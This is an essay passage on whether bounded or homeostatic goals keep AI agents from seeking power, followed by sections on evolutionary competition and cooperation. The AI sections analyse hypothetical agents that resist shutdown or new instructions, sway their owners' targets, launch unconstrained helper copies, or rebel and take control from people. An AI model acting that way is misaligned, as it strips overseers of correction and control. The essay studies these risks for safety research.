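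According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the proposal depends on making robots vulnerable. Today's robots don't need to look after themselves because people keep them powered and repaired. A robot with a soft skin full of sensors could detect a cut and start to repair it. Man and Damasio hope that such a robot would discover its basic goals for itself and find new ways to protect itself. As a safeguard, they suggest empathy, which would link the robot's feelings to those of others.

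In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested part of the idea in software. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the network. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the network compared its accuracy on the most recent images with and without the change, and accepted the change only if accuracy improved.

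The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that a 0 might count as a 9. When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating network. With a swap after every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network continued to improve.

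This shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the rules keep changing, but it doesn't show that vulnerability helps. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically. In their published pseudocode, the network also makes only changes it has just tested, even if it has misclassified the digit, so it is unclear how much a mistake could harm it. The learning rate had no set point either, as the network used whichever rate gave the higher accuracy. Man and colleagues recognise that their larger project of building robots for self-preservation carries risks.

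### What a homeostatic agent maximises

Like the thermostat, these more complex homeostatic agents can count as maximisers. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses algorithms that maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, as other forms of reinforcement learning do. The agent with food and water also maximises its score, which can't rise above zero.

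The equation for total reward implies a similar ceiling. Drive is never negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, the drive at the start. An agent that begins with a drive of 10 can never receive more than 10 in total reward, however long it lives and whatever it controls. The paperclip machine has no such ceiling. Both agents maximise something, but they differ in the shape of the function they maximise, and people who take one or the other as a model for AI disagree about that shape.

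A homeostatic system's behaviour also depends on which quantities it regulates. The mathematics doesn't limit set points to modest quantities such as body temperature. A designer could set a target of ten trillion paperclips, or have a machine keep a fixed share of the world's computers under its control. Pihlakas's agents regulate food and water in a simulated body, whereas Man and Damasio propose machines whose overarching goal is their own survival. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, such a machine would have a reason to protect itself even with no task to do.

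## Does a bounded goal remove the reason to seek power?

Unlike the paperclip machine, a homeostatic agent can run out of things to do. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Pihlakas argues that this makes homeostatic goals much safer. A homeostatic agent with a target of 100 paperclips works until it has roughly 100. If its other goals are also close to their targets, it then does nothing, rather than searching the universe for further improvements. Pihlakas thinks such an agent might still seriously harm individuals by accident, but is less likely to affect whole nations.

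Pihlakas's argument relies on the agent having several goals, each with a squared loss like the one in the food and water example. Putting more effort into one goal then soon does less good than working on the others. He applies the same reasoning to safety. An agent that wanted to be certain it was safe might spend all the resources it could find on checking, so he would limit that goal too.

Pihlakas also expects a homeostatic agent to accept interruption, because an agent that has met its targets has little to lose when someone gives it new ones. Designers can build the agent to expect its targets to change, so that it gains little from planning far ahead. They can also make avoiding harm to its operators one of its goals. He would still let the agent offer honest arguments against an instruction.

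He calls homeostasis necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent. One of the open problems he lists is targets that the agent can't reach. Suppose a goal has a target of 10 and is stuck at 0. One unit of progress would reduce the loss by 19, more than a unit of progress on any goal within nine units of its target. The agent may therefore neglect everything else for a goal it will never meet, unless it can learn to give up.

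A bounded goal therefore restrains an agent only while the agent can meet it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares an AI system's wants to hunger and proposes that developers satisfy those that are easy to meet, such as a wish for positive reinforcement. But Redwood Research doesn't expect this to be enough once such systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

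### An agent that is never sure it has finished

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to having exactly 100 paperclips and 0 to having any other number. If it is 99 per cent sure it has 100, its expected utility is 0.99. A recount that raised its confidence to 99.9 per cent would add 0.009, and another that raised it to 99.99 per cent would add 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent will keep counting if no other action has higher expected utility, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

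The best reply is to penalise effort. If each recount takes 0.001 off the agent's score, it will make the first and skip the second. If better technology reduces the effort, and the penalty falls to 0.00001, it will continue until it is 99.999 per cent sure and then stop. A more capable agent will therefore do more, but not endlessly. The penalty also has to include what other people lose, because an agent that counts only its own computing time has no reason to avoid using someone else's computers.

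A related problem, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is that an agent may have reason to guard what it has achieved. They argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. It could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

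Squared losses make this worse in one respect. A 1 per cent chance that the agent has 99 paperclips instead of 100 adds only 0.01 to its expected loss, so it can ignore small miscounts. A 1 per cent chance that a thief takes all 100 adds 100, ten thousand times as much. Pihlakas has a good answer. Someone who orders 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away and use them, so the agent has no need to keep the number at 100 once it has delivered them. The answer doesn't cover goals that require upkeep, such as running a power grid.

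Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Pihlakas about the effect of having many goals. They think that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be impossible to satisfy completely. The AI would then prefer to spend all the remaining resources in the universe on that goal. Similarly, a person's desire for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but a desire to improve the world may not be, and someone who has both will always want something more.

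That conclusion follows only if using the resources wouldn't damage anything else the agent cares about. Pihlakas accepts that some goals, such as making money, have no natural limit, but he wants each extra gain to matter less than the last. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested formulas for this in small simulated worlds in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. One formula scores a gain of x as ln(x + 1) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ, then averages the scores across the agent's goals. A gain of 100 paperclips scores about 4.6 and a safety violation of size 2 scores about −6.4, so the agent won't commit the violation to get the paperclips. Even a gain of a billion paperclips would justify a violation of only about size 3.

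Such a formula strongly protects whatever the safety goal measures, but nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind an AI that doesn't care about people at all. They argue that even if a few solar systems would satisfy it, it would start with the Earth's resources, and it might see people as a threat because they could build a rival. If they are right about its indifference, people wouldn't be safe just because it would eventually have enough.

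### Building a harder-working helper

In a comment on Pihlakas's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised what he called the standard concern about agents that optimise only mildly. He imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin would be too much work for it, but it could rent a server and run a copy of its own program without the aversion to effort. The copy would work tirelessly to make the paperclips more secure. Byrnes thought that having several goals wouldn't help, since the AI could attend to its other goals while the copy built the fortress.

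Suppose, for example, that a fortress would raise the AI's chance of success from 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent, a gain of 0.0099. Building it would take 0.05 in effort, while starting the copy would take only 0.001, so the AI leaves the fortress to the copy. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that the copy will wreck something the AI values at 1, that adds an expected loss of 0.01, and the AI is better off without a helper.

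Pihlakas agreed that an agent might do what Byrnes described, but denied that this would have almost no downside. Pihlakas argued that the main agent would be responsible for whatever its helper did, and that an agent with many goals might consider the side effects before launching a helper. Pihlakas added that a properly built helper would respect the main agent's other goals and stop adding to the walls once something else mattered more. Responsibility deters only an agent that cares about it or that people can punish. The point about side effects is stronger, but a very capable agent might build a helper that was safe for the agent's own goals and still dangerous to people.

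Byrnes's objection is strongest against an agent that is moderate only because it dislikes effort. A helper that does the work removes that reason for moderation, but it doesn't change a preference about results. An agent that prefers 100 paperclips to 120 has no use for a helper that would make 120, however little effort the helper takes to create.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any kind of moderation would last. *Can we just make it lazy?* compares a lazy AI to a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind, and concludes that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." (A satisficing AI accepts any option that is good enough.) In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that training an AI to avoid excessive effort would produce only a superficial habit, which would disappear as the AI became able to do things like cure cancer. They think planning to push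 the world in some direction is structurally simpler than planning to push it a little, but not too much, and without building anything that pushes harder.

They base this prediction on their experience of researching the problem and don't offer a proof. Aiming for a set amount of something is not obviously a more complicated goal than maximising it, since it is easy to penalise the squared distance from a target. It does seem difficult, though, to specify what counts as pushing too hard. They also expect companies to avoid lazy systems because such systems would make less money. That objection applies more to laziness than to bounded tasks, since a customer who orders 100 paperclips doesn't want a million.

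### Keeping a reserve

Some systems must never run out of a particular resource. A hospital needs a constant supply of electricity, and an animal that uses up its energy dies. Even when the target is modest, a larger reserve always makes the system less likely to run out.

Suppose that at each step a system gains one unit with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, independently of what happened before. Let r be the chance that its reserve ever falls one unit below its present level. It can fall immediately, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it rises by one, with probability 0.6, and then has to fall twice, which has a probability of r². This gives:

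r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Because the reserve tends to grow, it may never fall below its present level, so the chance that it ever does is 2/3 rather than 1. A reserve of n units runs out only if it reaches a new low n times, one unit lower each time, so the chance that it ever runs out is (2/3)ⁿ.

| Reserve | Chance of ever running out | Reduction from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
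| 5 units | 13% | 4.4 percentage points |
| 10 units | 1.7% | 0.6 percentage points |
| 20 units | 0.03% | 0.01 percentage points |

Each extra unit of reserve removes a third of the remaining risk of running out. The system always has some reason to add another unit, but that reason weakens quickly, and a small penalty per unit eventually outweighs it. If the system loses 1 point for each unit it holds and would lose 1,000 points by running out, it should stop at 15 units. If it would lose a million points by running out, it should stop at 32. Making failure a thousand times worse only about doubles the reserve, so it doesn't give the system a reason to gather everything within reach.

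This reassuring result depends on gains being more likely than losses. If they were equally likely, the system would eventually run out, and a bigger reserve would only postpone that. The model also assumes the system loses only one unit at a time. A reserve of 20 units gives much less protection against a war or an earthquake that could destroy all of it at once.

Better odds can also protect a system more than a larger reserve. If the chance of a gain rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance that a system with 10 units ever runs out falls from 1.7 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. At the old odds, it would need about 21 units to be equally safe. A system that can improve its odds by changing its surroundings may therefore prefer that to storing more.

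### Controlling the surroundings

According to Ashby's law of requisite variety (*An Introduction to Cybernetics*, 1956), a regulator can hold a system at one outcome only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances the system faces. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances, and no single response gives the same outcome for any two of them. A regulator with four responses must use at least one response for three or more disturbances, so at least three outcomes remain possible. It needs 12 responses to guarantee one outcome.

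A thermostat that controls only a heater can't keep a room at 20 degrees in a heatwave. The owner could add an air conditioner, which gives the thermostat another response, or insulate the walls, which keeps some disturbances out, or accept anything between 18 and 26 degrees. People can be disturbances too. If someone keeps opening a window, a more capable system might turn up the heating or lock the window.

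Stability can therefore require a great deal of power, and the law explains how a goal can be bounded without limiting the means needed to achieve it. An agent that had to hold the world's average temperature at a fixed value, for example, might need influence over power stations, farms and governments.

However, a regulator won't necessarily try to get what Ashby's law requires for successful regulation. A household thermostat that can't cope with a heatwave fails without trying to gain more control. An agent has a reason to gain more control only if it can plan how to do so and expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Designers can also reduce the need for control by choosing a narrow task or a wide target range. In the example with 12 disturbances, allowing three acceptable outcomes could cut the number of responses needed to four.

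### When shutdown is itself a failure

An agent that regulates something outside itself has different incentives regarding shutdown from one that regulates its own survival. Suppose an agent controls a room's temperature, and its hourly loss is the square of the gap between that temperature and 20 degrees. If someone switches it off on a mild day and the room stays at 20, its loss is zero. If the room falls to 15, the loss is 25 an hour, so the agent has an instrumental reason to stay on, much like Russell's coffee robot. That reason disappears if the owner connects another heater that keeps the room at 20.

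Now suppose the other agent regulates its own battery, which has a target charge of 10, and counts being switched off as a charge of 0. Shutdown then produces a loss of 100 an hour, whatever is happening in the room. A replacement wouldn't reduce this loss, because it depends on the original agent's own charge. Man and Damasio's proposal to make self-preservation a machine's overarching goal would give the machine this reason to resist shutdown.

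Designers can change the result by changing how they score an agent that is off. A homeostatic agent's score is never above zero. If scoring stops at shutdown, so that later deviations don't count, no future scores higher than being off, and a future with constant small deviations scores lower. An agent of either kind would then have a reason to seek shutdown, which is safer in some situations but makes the agent little use for tasks such as heating a room.

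Even an outside task can create a strong reason to stay on if it never ends. A loss of 25 an hour, for example, adds up to 219,000 over a year. Pihlakas recognises that a goal can be bounded at each moment but unbounded across time, as when a person has had enough novelty for one day but wants more the next. An agent that wants only a limited amount at once may therefore still want to keep control indefinitely.

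### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer whose goal is an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets this goal once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. This solves the problem of certainty, because the agent gains nothing from counting again.

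A bounded goal doesn't solve the problem of delegation. As Armstrong's title suggests, becoming a maximiser might be an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. If a modest plan would also reach the threshold, the satisficer has no particular reason to prefer either plan, so it could treat buying a box of paperclips and seizing a factory as equally acceptable.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that use safety to choose between acceptable plans. The designer sets a target range for the expected total of each quantity, such as 95 to 105 paperclips and no more than two hours of work. The agent uses a model of its environment to find plans within those ranges, then selects one by further criteria, such as how little it changes the agent's surroundings. This is clearly better than being indifferent between acceptable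 plans, but it requires a criterion that separates dangerous plans from safe ones and a model good enough to predict the danger.

Quantilising, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on chance instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A quantiliser starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by expected utility and chooses at random from the best few per cent.

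Choosing from the top 1 per cent makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was originally. If a human trader had a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a disastrous plan, the quantiliser's chance is at most 1 in 10,000. A maximiser would choose the plan every time if it had the highest expected utility. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilisers, notes that a designer can change the percentage to make them more effective but riskier, or safer but less effective.

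The protection weakens with repetition. If each decision carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63 per cent. The guarantee also depends on the original actions being safe. Human traders rarely try to take over the world, but nobody knows what ordinary behaviour would be for an AI system doing something no person has done.

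### Making extra resources matter less

Another remedy changes how much an agent values additional resources. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers train AI systems to have a concave utility function, one that rises more slowly as resources grow. A system like this would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its other goals turned out badly, people could pay it not to rebel. One of their examples is:

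u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars. Having nothing has a utility of 0, and no amount of wealth has a utility above 1. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Rebelling then has an expected utility of at most 0.5, even if success would bring the whole universe. An offer of about $394 makes cooperation the better choice if the system thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay. Paid over time, that is roughly ten cents a day. A system that valued each extra dollar equally would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe.

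Any offer fails once the system thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. If it puts the chance of success at 95 per cent and the chance of payment at 90 per cent, cooperation is worth at most 0.9 to it, while taking the universe is worth about 0.95. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They see the proposal as protection against systems that are powerful but still unsure of winning, and think those systems could then help make later ones safe.

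They answer the worry about stability by pointing out that a system with this utility function satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, so nobody can exploit its preferences to drain its resources. The system also has no reason to build a helper that doesn't mind risk, because it would judge the helper's gambles by its own utility function. It is less certain that training can produce the right preferences at very high stakes. In their first experiments, language models that had learned caution with small sums kept much, but not all, of that caution with astronomically large ones.

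Too much caution creates other dangers. If the number 0.01 in the formula were 1, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394. Concave functions can also have an upper bound but no lower bound, as squared losses do, so the worst outcomes can dominate an agent's decisions. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a risk-averse system concerned only with human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a small risk of something worse.

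*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting separate limits on each kind of behaviour. Hormesis is a pattern in which a small dose of something helps and a large dose harms, as with coffee. In the paper's model, each paperclip an AI makes gives people a brief benefit followed by a smaller but longer-lasting cost. If the AI makes paperclips too quickly, the costs build up faster than they fade.

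They applied this to a simulated office with ten workers. The best rate was 0.015 paperclips a minute, or about one an hour, and the upper limit was about 0.025, or 1.5 an hour. The best size for a single batch was five paperclips, and 12 was too many. The researchers adjusted the model to give the best rate and batch size they wanted, so these figures don't show that the method can discover safe limits. They hope that an AI could estimate limits for new behaviours from similar ones and ask people about unfamiliar cases. They acknowledge that the model rests on assumptions about human emotions that nobody has fully tested. Even with a limit on making paperclips, an AI could keep guarding them unless guarding also had a limit.

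### Goals that end or depend on instructions

An agent that doesn't care about the distant future has less reason to seek power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) proves that, in its model, an agent gains by taking control from people only if γ, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, is above some threshold. Suppose taking control reduces output by 10 units now and adds one unit at every later step. The added output is worth γ/(1 − γ) to the agent, so taking control is worthwhile only if γ is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent with γ at 0.9 values the added output at 9 and leaves people in control, while one with γ at 0.95 values it at 19 and takes control.

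A deadline has a similar effect. If the agent's task ends in five steps, spending ten units would gain it at most five, so it has no reason to try. A deadline works well against stockpiling reserves and guarding indefinitely, but only if gaining power takes longer than the task. A fast enough system might take control within minutes and use it to finish a job due that afternoon. An agent with a deadline would also have no reason to avoid damage that appeared afterward, or to make sure that its helpers stopped when it did.

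An agent with a bounded goal can still have a reason to resist new instructions. Suppose an agent with a fixed target of 100 paperclips has made them all, and its owner now wants none. Under its current target, having no paperclips would mean a loss of 10,000, so the agent would do better by preventing the change. Pihlakas's claim that homeostatic agents accept new targets therefore depends on how designers define the goal. If the goal is to match whatever number the owner currently asks for, the new instruction changes what counts as success, and ignoring it would create the loss.

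But the agent could succeed by influencing the instruction. If it had 60 paperclips, persuading the owner to ask for 60 might be easier than making 40 more. Pihlakas says an agent should neither resist nor cause changes to its targets, and that researchers still have to work out and test how to achieve this. Researchers could score the agent against what the owner would have asked for without its influence, but they would then have to work out what that was.

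## Does natural selection favour accumulation or cooperation?

A designer can choose how much of something a machine seeks, but animals got their appetites from natural selection, in which inherited traits become more common when the organisms that have them leave more surviving offspring than others. An organism with three surviving offspring is doing well if its neighbours have two and badly if they have four. Because success is relative, a trait can spread even if it leaves the whole population worse off, and a trait that would benefit everyone can disappear.

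### Capturing more energy

The American biophysicist Alfred Lotka, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), started from Ludwig Boltzmann's idea that living things compete above all for available energy. Organisms that capture more of it, and use it to survive and reproduce, should become more common. A species that can tap unused energy should also spread, increasing the total flow of energy through living things. Lotka's example was American farming, which then produced enough food for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested them twice a year, the same fields could feed twice as many. He concluded that selection tends to make the flow of energy as large as the constraints on the system allow.

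He also thought that scarcity and abundance favour different abilities. When the supply of energy is fixed, the most economical organism has the advantage. When there is energy to spare, economy still helps, but eventually the competing species will be equally economical, and the one better at tapping new sources will win. *Shifts in competition outcomes between two Daphnia species* describes a simulation that fits this idea. The species of water flea that could live on less was more numerous when the two shared a small supply of good food, but its rival dominated the first population peak when food was plentiful.

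Lotka admitted that he had not established what "compatible with the constraints" meant. This is a serious gap, because if theorists can choose the constraints after seeing the result, almost any outcome will fit his principle.

In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton added that speed and efficiency conflict. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, explain this with a pulley on which a falling weight lifts a load. Suppose the falling weight is 10 kilograms and the load rises at a speed proportional to the difference between the two weights. Useful power is the load multiplied by its speed, so a 9-kilogram load gives 9 × 1 = 9 and a 1-kilogram load gives 1 × 9 = 9. A 5-kilogram load gives 5 × 5 = 25, the maximum, although half the energy is wasted. Power here means useful energy per unit of time, not the ability to bring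 about a wide range of outcomes. Odum's maximum power principle holds that the systems that prevail run at this peak.

The evidence for the principle is thin. Hall and McWhirter support it, but they report that Odum never really tested it and sometimes said that a direct test might be impossible. They cite a study of a Puerto Rican forest, which found that the energy trees captured by photosynthesis, minus what they used in respiration, was highest halfway up the mountain, as the researchers had predicted. But the lower slopes were hot, which raised respiration, and the upper slopes were cloudy, so we might expect a peak in between whether or not selection maximises power. Hall and McWhirter also list machines ranging from a 3-horsepower Roman water mill to a nuclear plant of about 1.5 million horsepower. The list shows that people have learned to use more energy, but not that societies died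 out because they used less.

A rival principle, the R\* rule, predicts that the species that can survive on the lowest level of a scarce resource will win. It has strong support, mostly from experiments on microbes. *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem* (Ju and DeAngelis, 2008) compared the two principles in a model of trees that could put their energy into leaves, roots or wood. The trees that won the competition neither took in the most energy nor survived on the least nutrient.

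### Growing until something runs out

Living things tend to multiply until something stops them. A common model of this is:

Growth = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate per individual when there is plenty of room, and K is the largest population the environment can support. Suppose K is 1,000 and r is 0.5 a year. A population of 100 grows by 45 a year, one of 500 grows by 125, and one of 1,000 doesn't grow.

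Growth stops at 1,000 because crowding and hunger raise deaths or reduce births until deaths equal births. This resembles homeostasis with a set point of 1,000, though no individual is aiming for that number. The population may not settle at all. In an earlier paper, *Analytical Note on Certain Rhythmic Relations in Organic Systems* (1920), Lotka modelled a plant and an animal that eats it. The animals multiply until they have eaten too many of the plants, then starve until the plants recover, and the cycle can repeat forever.

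Competition may drive a species extinct. The Russian biologist G. F. Gause grew three species of the single-celled *Paramecium*, and each reached a stable population when grown alone. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence* reports that when he grew them in pairs, one species died out alongside a competitor that ate the same floating bacteria, but coexisted with another that mainly ate yeast. Georgia Tech reported a larger experiment with 165 small cultures of single-celled organisms. Every species survived on its own, but in more than half of the cultures with two species, one drove the other extinct.

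Competition can also destroy a resource that everyone needs, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the tragedy of the commons. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* models microbes in a tank with a steady supply of nutrients. Cooperators make an enzyme that turns the nutrients into food for all, while cheaters eat the food without making the enzyme. Cooperators can survive indefinitely on their own, but if even a few cheaters appear, the cooperators' share of the population falls until there is too little enzyme to feed either group, and both die out. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a population adapts in a way that threatens its own survival. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores*, this occurs in many ecological models, but few researchers have looked for it in experiments.

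People overuse commons too. About one in four of the world's fisheries collapsed between 1950 and 2000, according to *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures*. But collapse isn't inevitable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule dating from the early sixteenth century allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Villagers could easily see who was breaking the rule, and they had to go on living together.

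### Why animals stop

Selection can favour restraint even when an animal has no rivals. Once its stomach is full, more food brings little benefit, and looking for it uses time and may attract predators. Fat protects a small bird from starvation but also slows its escape. In 1995 Andrew Gosler, Jeremy Greenwood and Christopher Perrins reported that great tits in an English wood became lighter after sparrowhawks returned.

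When an animal should stop collecting food depends on what it can do with a surplus. A lion can't keep meat fresh for long, whereas honeybees store enough honey to last the winter. An animal that can store food or turn it into more offspring has more to gain from collecting beyond its immediate needs. In *Energy and Evolution*, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that selection maximises the energy available for growth and reproduction. He used the term "surrogate resources" for things that organisms evolve to acquire because they lead to more energy. A feeding territory would be an example.

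Having more offspring has drawbacks too. According to life-history theory, organisms divide limited resources between growth, survival and reproduction, so the energy a parent uses to raise its young isn't available for its own upkeep. When researchers in the Netherlands added chicks to kestrels' nests, the parents worked harder and were more likely to die the following winter. A parent that raises fewer chicks this year may therefore leave more descendants over its lifetime.

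Brown, Hall and Sibly (2018), in *Equal fitness paradigm explained by a trade-off between generation time and energy*, found a similar trade-off across species. Small organisms produce new tissue faster for their size, but have shorter lives. The researchers fitted two equations to data on organisms from microbes to whales and trees:

G = 3.0 × M^0.25 and B = 2.54 × M^−0.25

M is body mass in grams, G is generation length in years, and B is the grams of new tissue produced each year per gram of body. A one-gram organism has a generation of 3 years and produces 2.54 grams per gram each year. A 10-kilogram organism has a generation ten times as long and produces a tenth as much tissue per gram each year, so both produce about 7.6 grams per gram of body over a generation.

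Brown and colleagues conclude that no way of life has a lasting advantage. In a University of Reading statement, they added that competitors soon counter any gain one kind of organism makes. The data show that using energy faster has a drawback, although individual species vary widely around the averages. But equal fitness is partly an assumption, because the calculation starts from populations in which each parent leaves one surviving offspring on average. Bownds (2025), in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*, quotes an essay in which Geerat Vermeij and colleagues argue that theorists reach opposite predictions depending on whether they assume life is in a steady state or has expanded over its history.

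Some experiments suggest that a population can take more resources without a loss elsewhere. In *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production*, three species evolved over many generations of competition to produce a greater total volume of living cells, with no loss in their maximum growth rates. Some did this with more cells and others with bigger ones. Lotka might have expected this increase in production.

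### How cooperation can evolve

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak defines a cooperator as an individual that reduces its own reproductive success by an amount, c, to raise another's by an amount, b. A defector does neither. Suppose b is 3 and c is 1. In a large, well-mixed population with equal numbers of each, every individual receives 1.5 on average. Defectors keep all of it, but cooperators are left with 0.5, so defectors become more common. Selection therefore replaces cooperators with defectors, even though the average net gain is 2 when everyone cooperates and 0 when everyone defects.

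*The Meaning of Death*, a paper on parasites whose cells sometimes kill themselves, explains that selection produces adaptations for the good of a group only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys the gains from cooperation. It is therefore a mistake to assume that animals cooperate for the good of their species. For cooperation to evolve, something must direct its benefits towards other cooperators.

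Family ties are one way for this to happen. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping a relative if:

rb > c

Here r is relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, rb is 1.5, more than the cost, so selection favours helping a sibling. For a cousin, r is 1/8 and rb is only 0.375, so selection doesn't favour helping. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the benefit weighted by relatedness would equal the loss of his own life.

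Hamilton's rule helps explain why worker ants give up their own reproduction to help relatives reproduce, as *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* describes. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on evolving robots. The rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve, even though the robots' genes interacted in ways that broke some of its usual assumptions. Biologists still argue about how to interpret the rule, and the articles introduced in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* include a debate about whether it can identify the causes of social behaviour.

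Unrelated animals can cooperate if they meet repeatedly. If w is the chance of another round after each one, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). A player using the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the same benefit and cost, two such players each gain 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w). A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore gains more than defecting if 2/(1 − w) is more than 3, that is, if w is above 1/3. If w is 1/2, for example, cooperating gains 4 and defecting gains 3.

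This shows that cooperation can last once it is common, but it may not get started, because a single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in the first round with each of them and never makes it back. One accidental defection can also set off a long series of retaliations. A more generous version of tit-for-tat can end these by forgiving a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 in this example. The calculation also assumes that each player has something to offer the other, but an animal strong enough to take what it wants has little reason to earn a weaker one's help.

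Nowak gives five rules of this kind:

| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | Relatedness is above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | The chance of another round is above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | The chance of knowing someone's reputation is above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | Individuals have fewer than 3 neighbours on average |
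| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | The maximum group size is less than twice the number of groups |

In indirect reciprocity, individuals help those who have a reputation for helping others. In network reciprocity, cooperators form clusters and mostly help one another. Group selection favours cooperation if groups of cooperators grow and split faster than groups of defectors, by enough to outweigh the defectors' advantage inside each group. If groups can have up to ten members, for example, there must be more than five groups.

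These rules come from very simple models, and the one for groups assumes that selection is weak and groups rarely split. There may also be only four mechanisms instead of five, because Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, calculate that direct and indirect reciprocity change payoffs in the same way. Still, there is evidence that reciprocity occurs in nature. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* concerns mothers that nurse one another's calves. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* notes that human cooperation extends well beyond relatives.

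### When rivals become one organism

Nowak argues that new levels of organisation evolve when units that used to compete begin to cooperate. The mitochondria that supply most of the energy in our cells are descended from bacteria that once lived on their own. In a 1995 book, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such changes major transitions. Other examples are single cells joining into bodies and insects joining into colonies.

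These partnerships last mainly because the parts can no longer reproduce well on their own. A mitochondrion reaches the next generation only if its host's egg does. An animal's body usually grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells are genetically identical except for new mutations. Their relatedness is 1, so Hamilton's condition requires only that the benefit exceed the cost. Where interests still differ, enforcement can help maintain cooperation. For example, honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, but other workers usually eat them.

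Conflict within organisms never quite disappears. In most plants, mitochondria are inherited through seeds and not through pollen, and some mitochondrial genes stop the plant making pollen, which can leave it more energy for seeds. Cooperation inside an organism also doesn't stop it from harming others, as when a lion's cells work closely together to kill a zebra.

Cancer shows what can happen when the controls on competition inside a body fail. Healthy cells normally divide only when signals from other cells allow it, and many destroy themselves if they are badly damaged. Mutations can disable these controls. Cells that divide faster than their neighbours then become more common, using space and nutrients that healthy tissue needs. Selection within the body favours these cells, even though they may kill the body they depend on. Most cancers die with their host, although one spreads between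 Tasmanian devils through bites.

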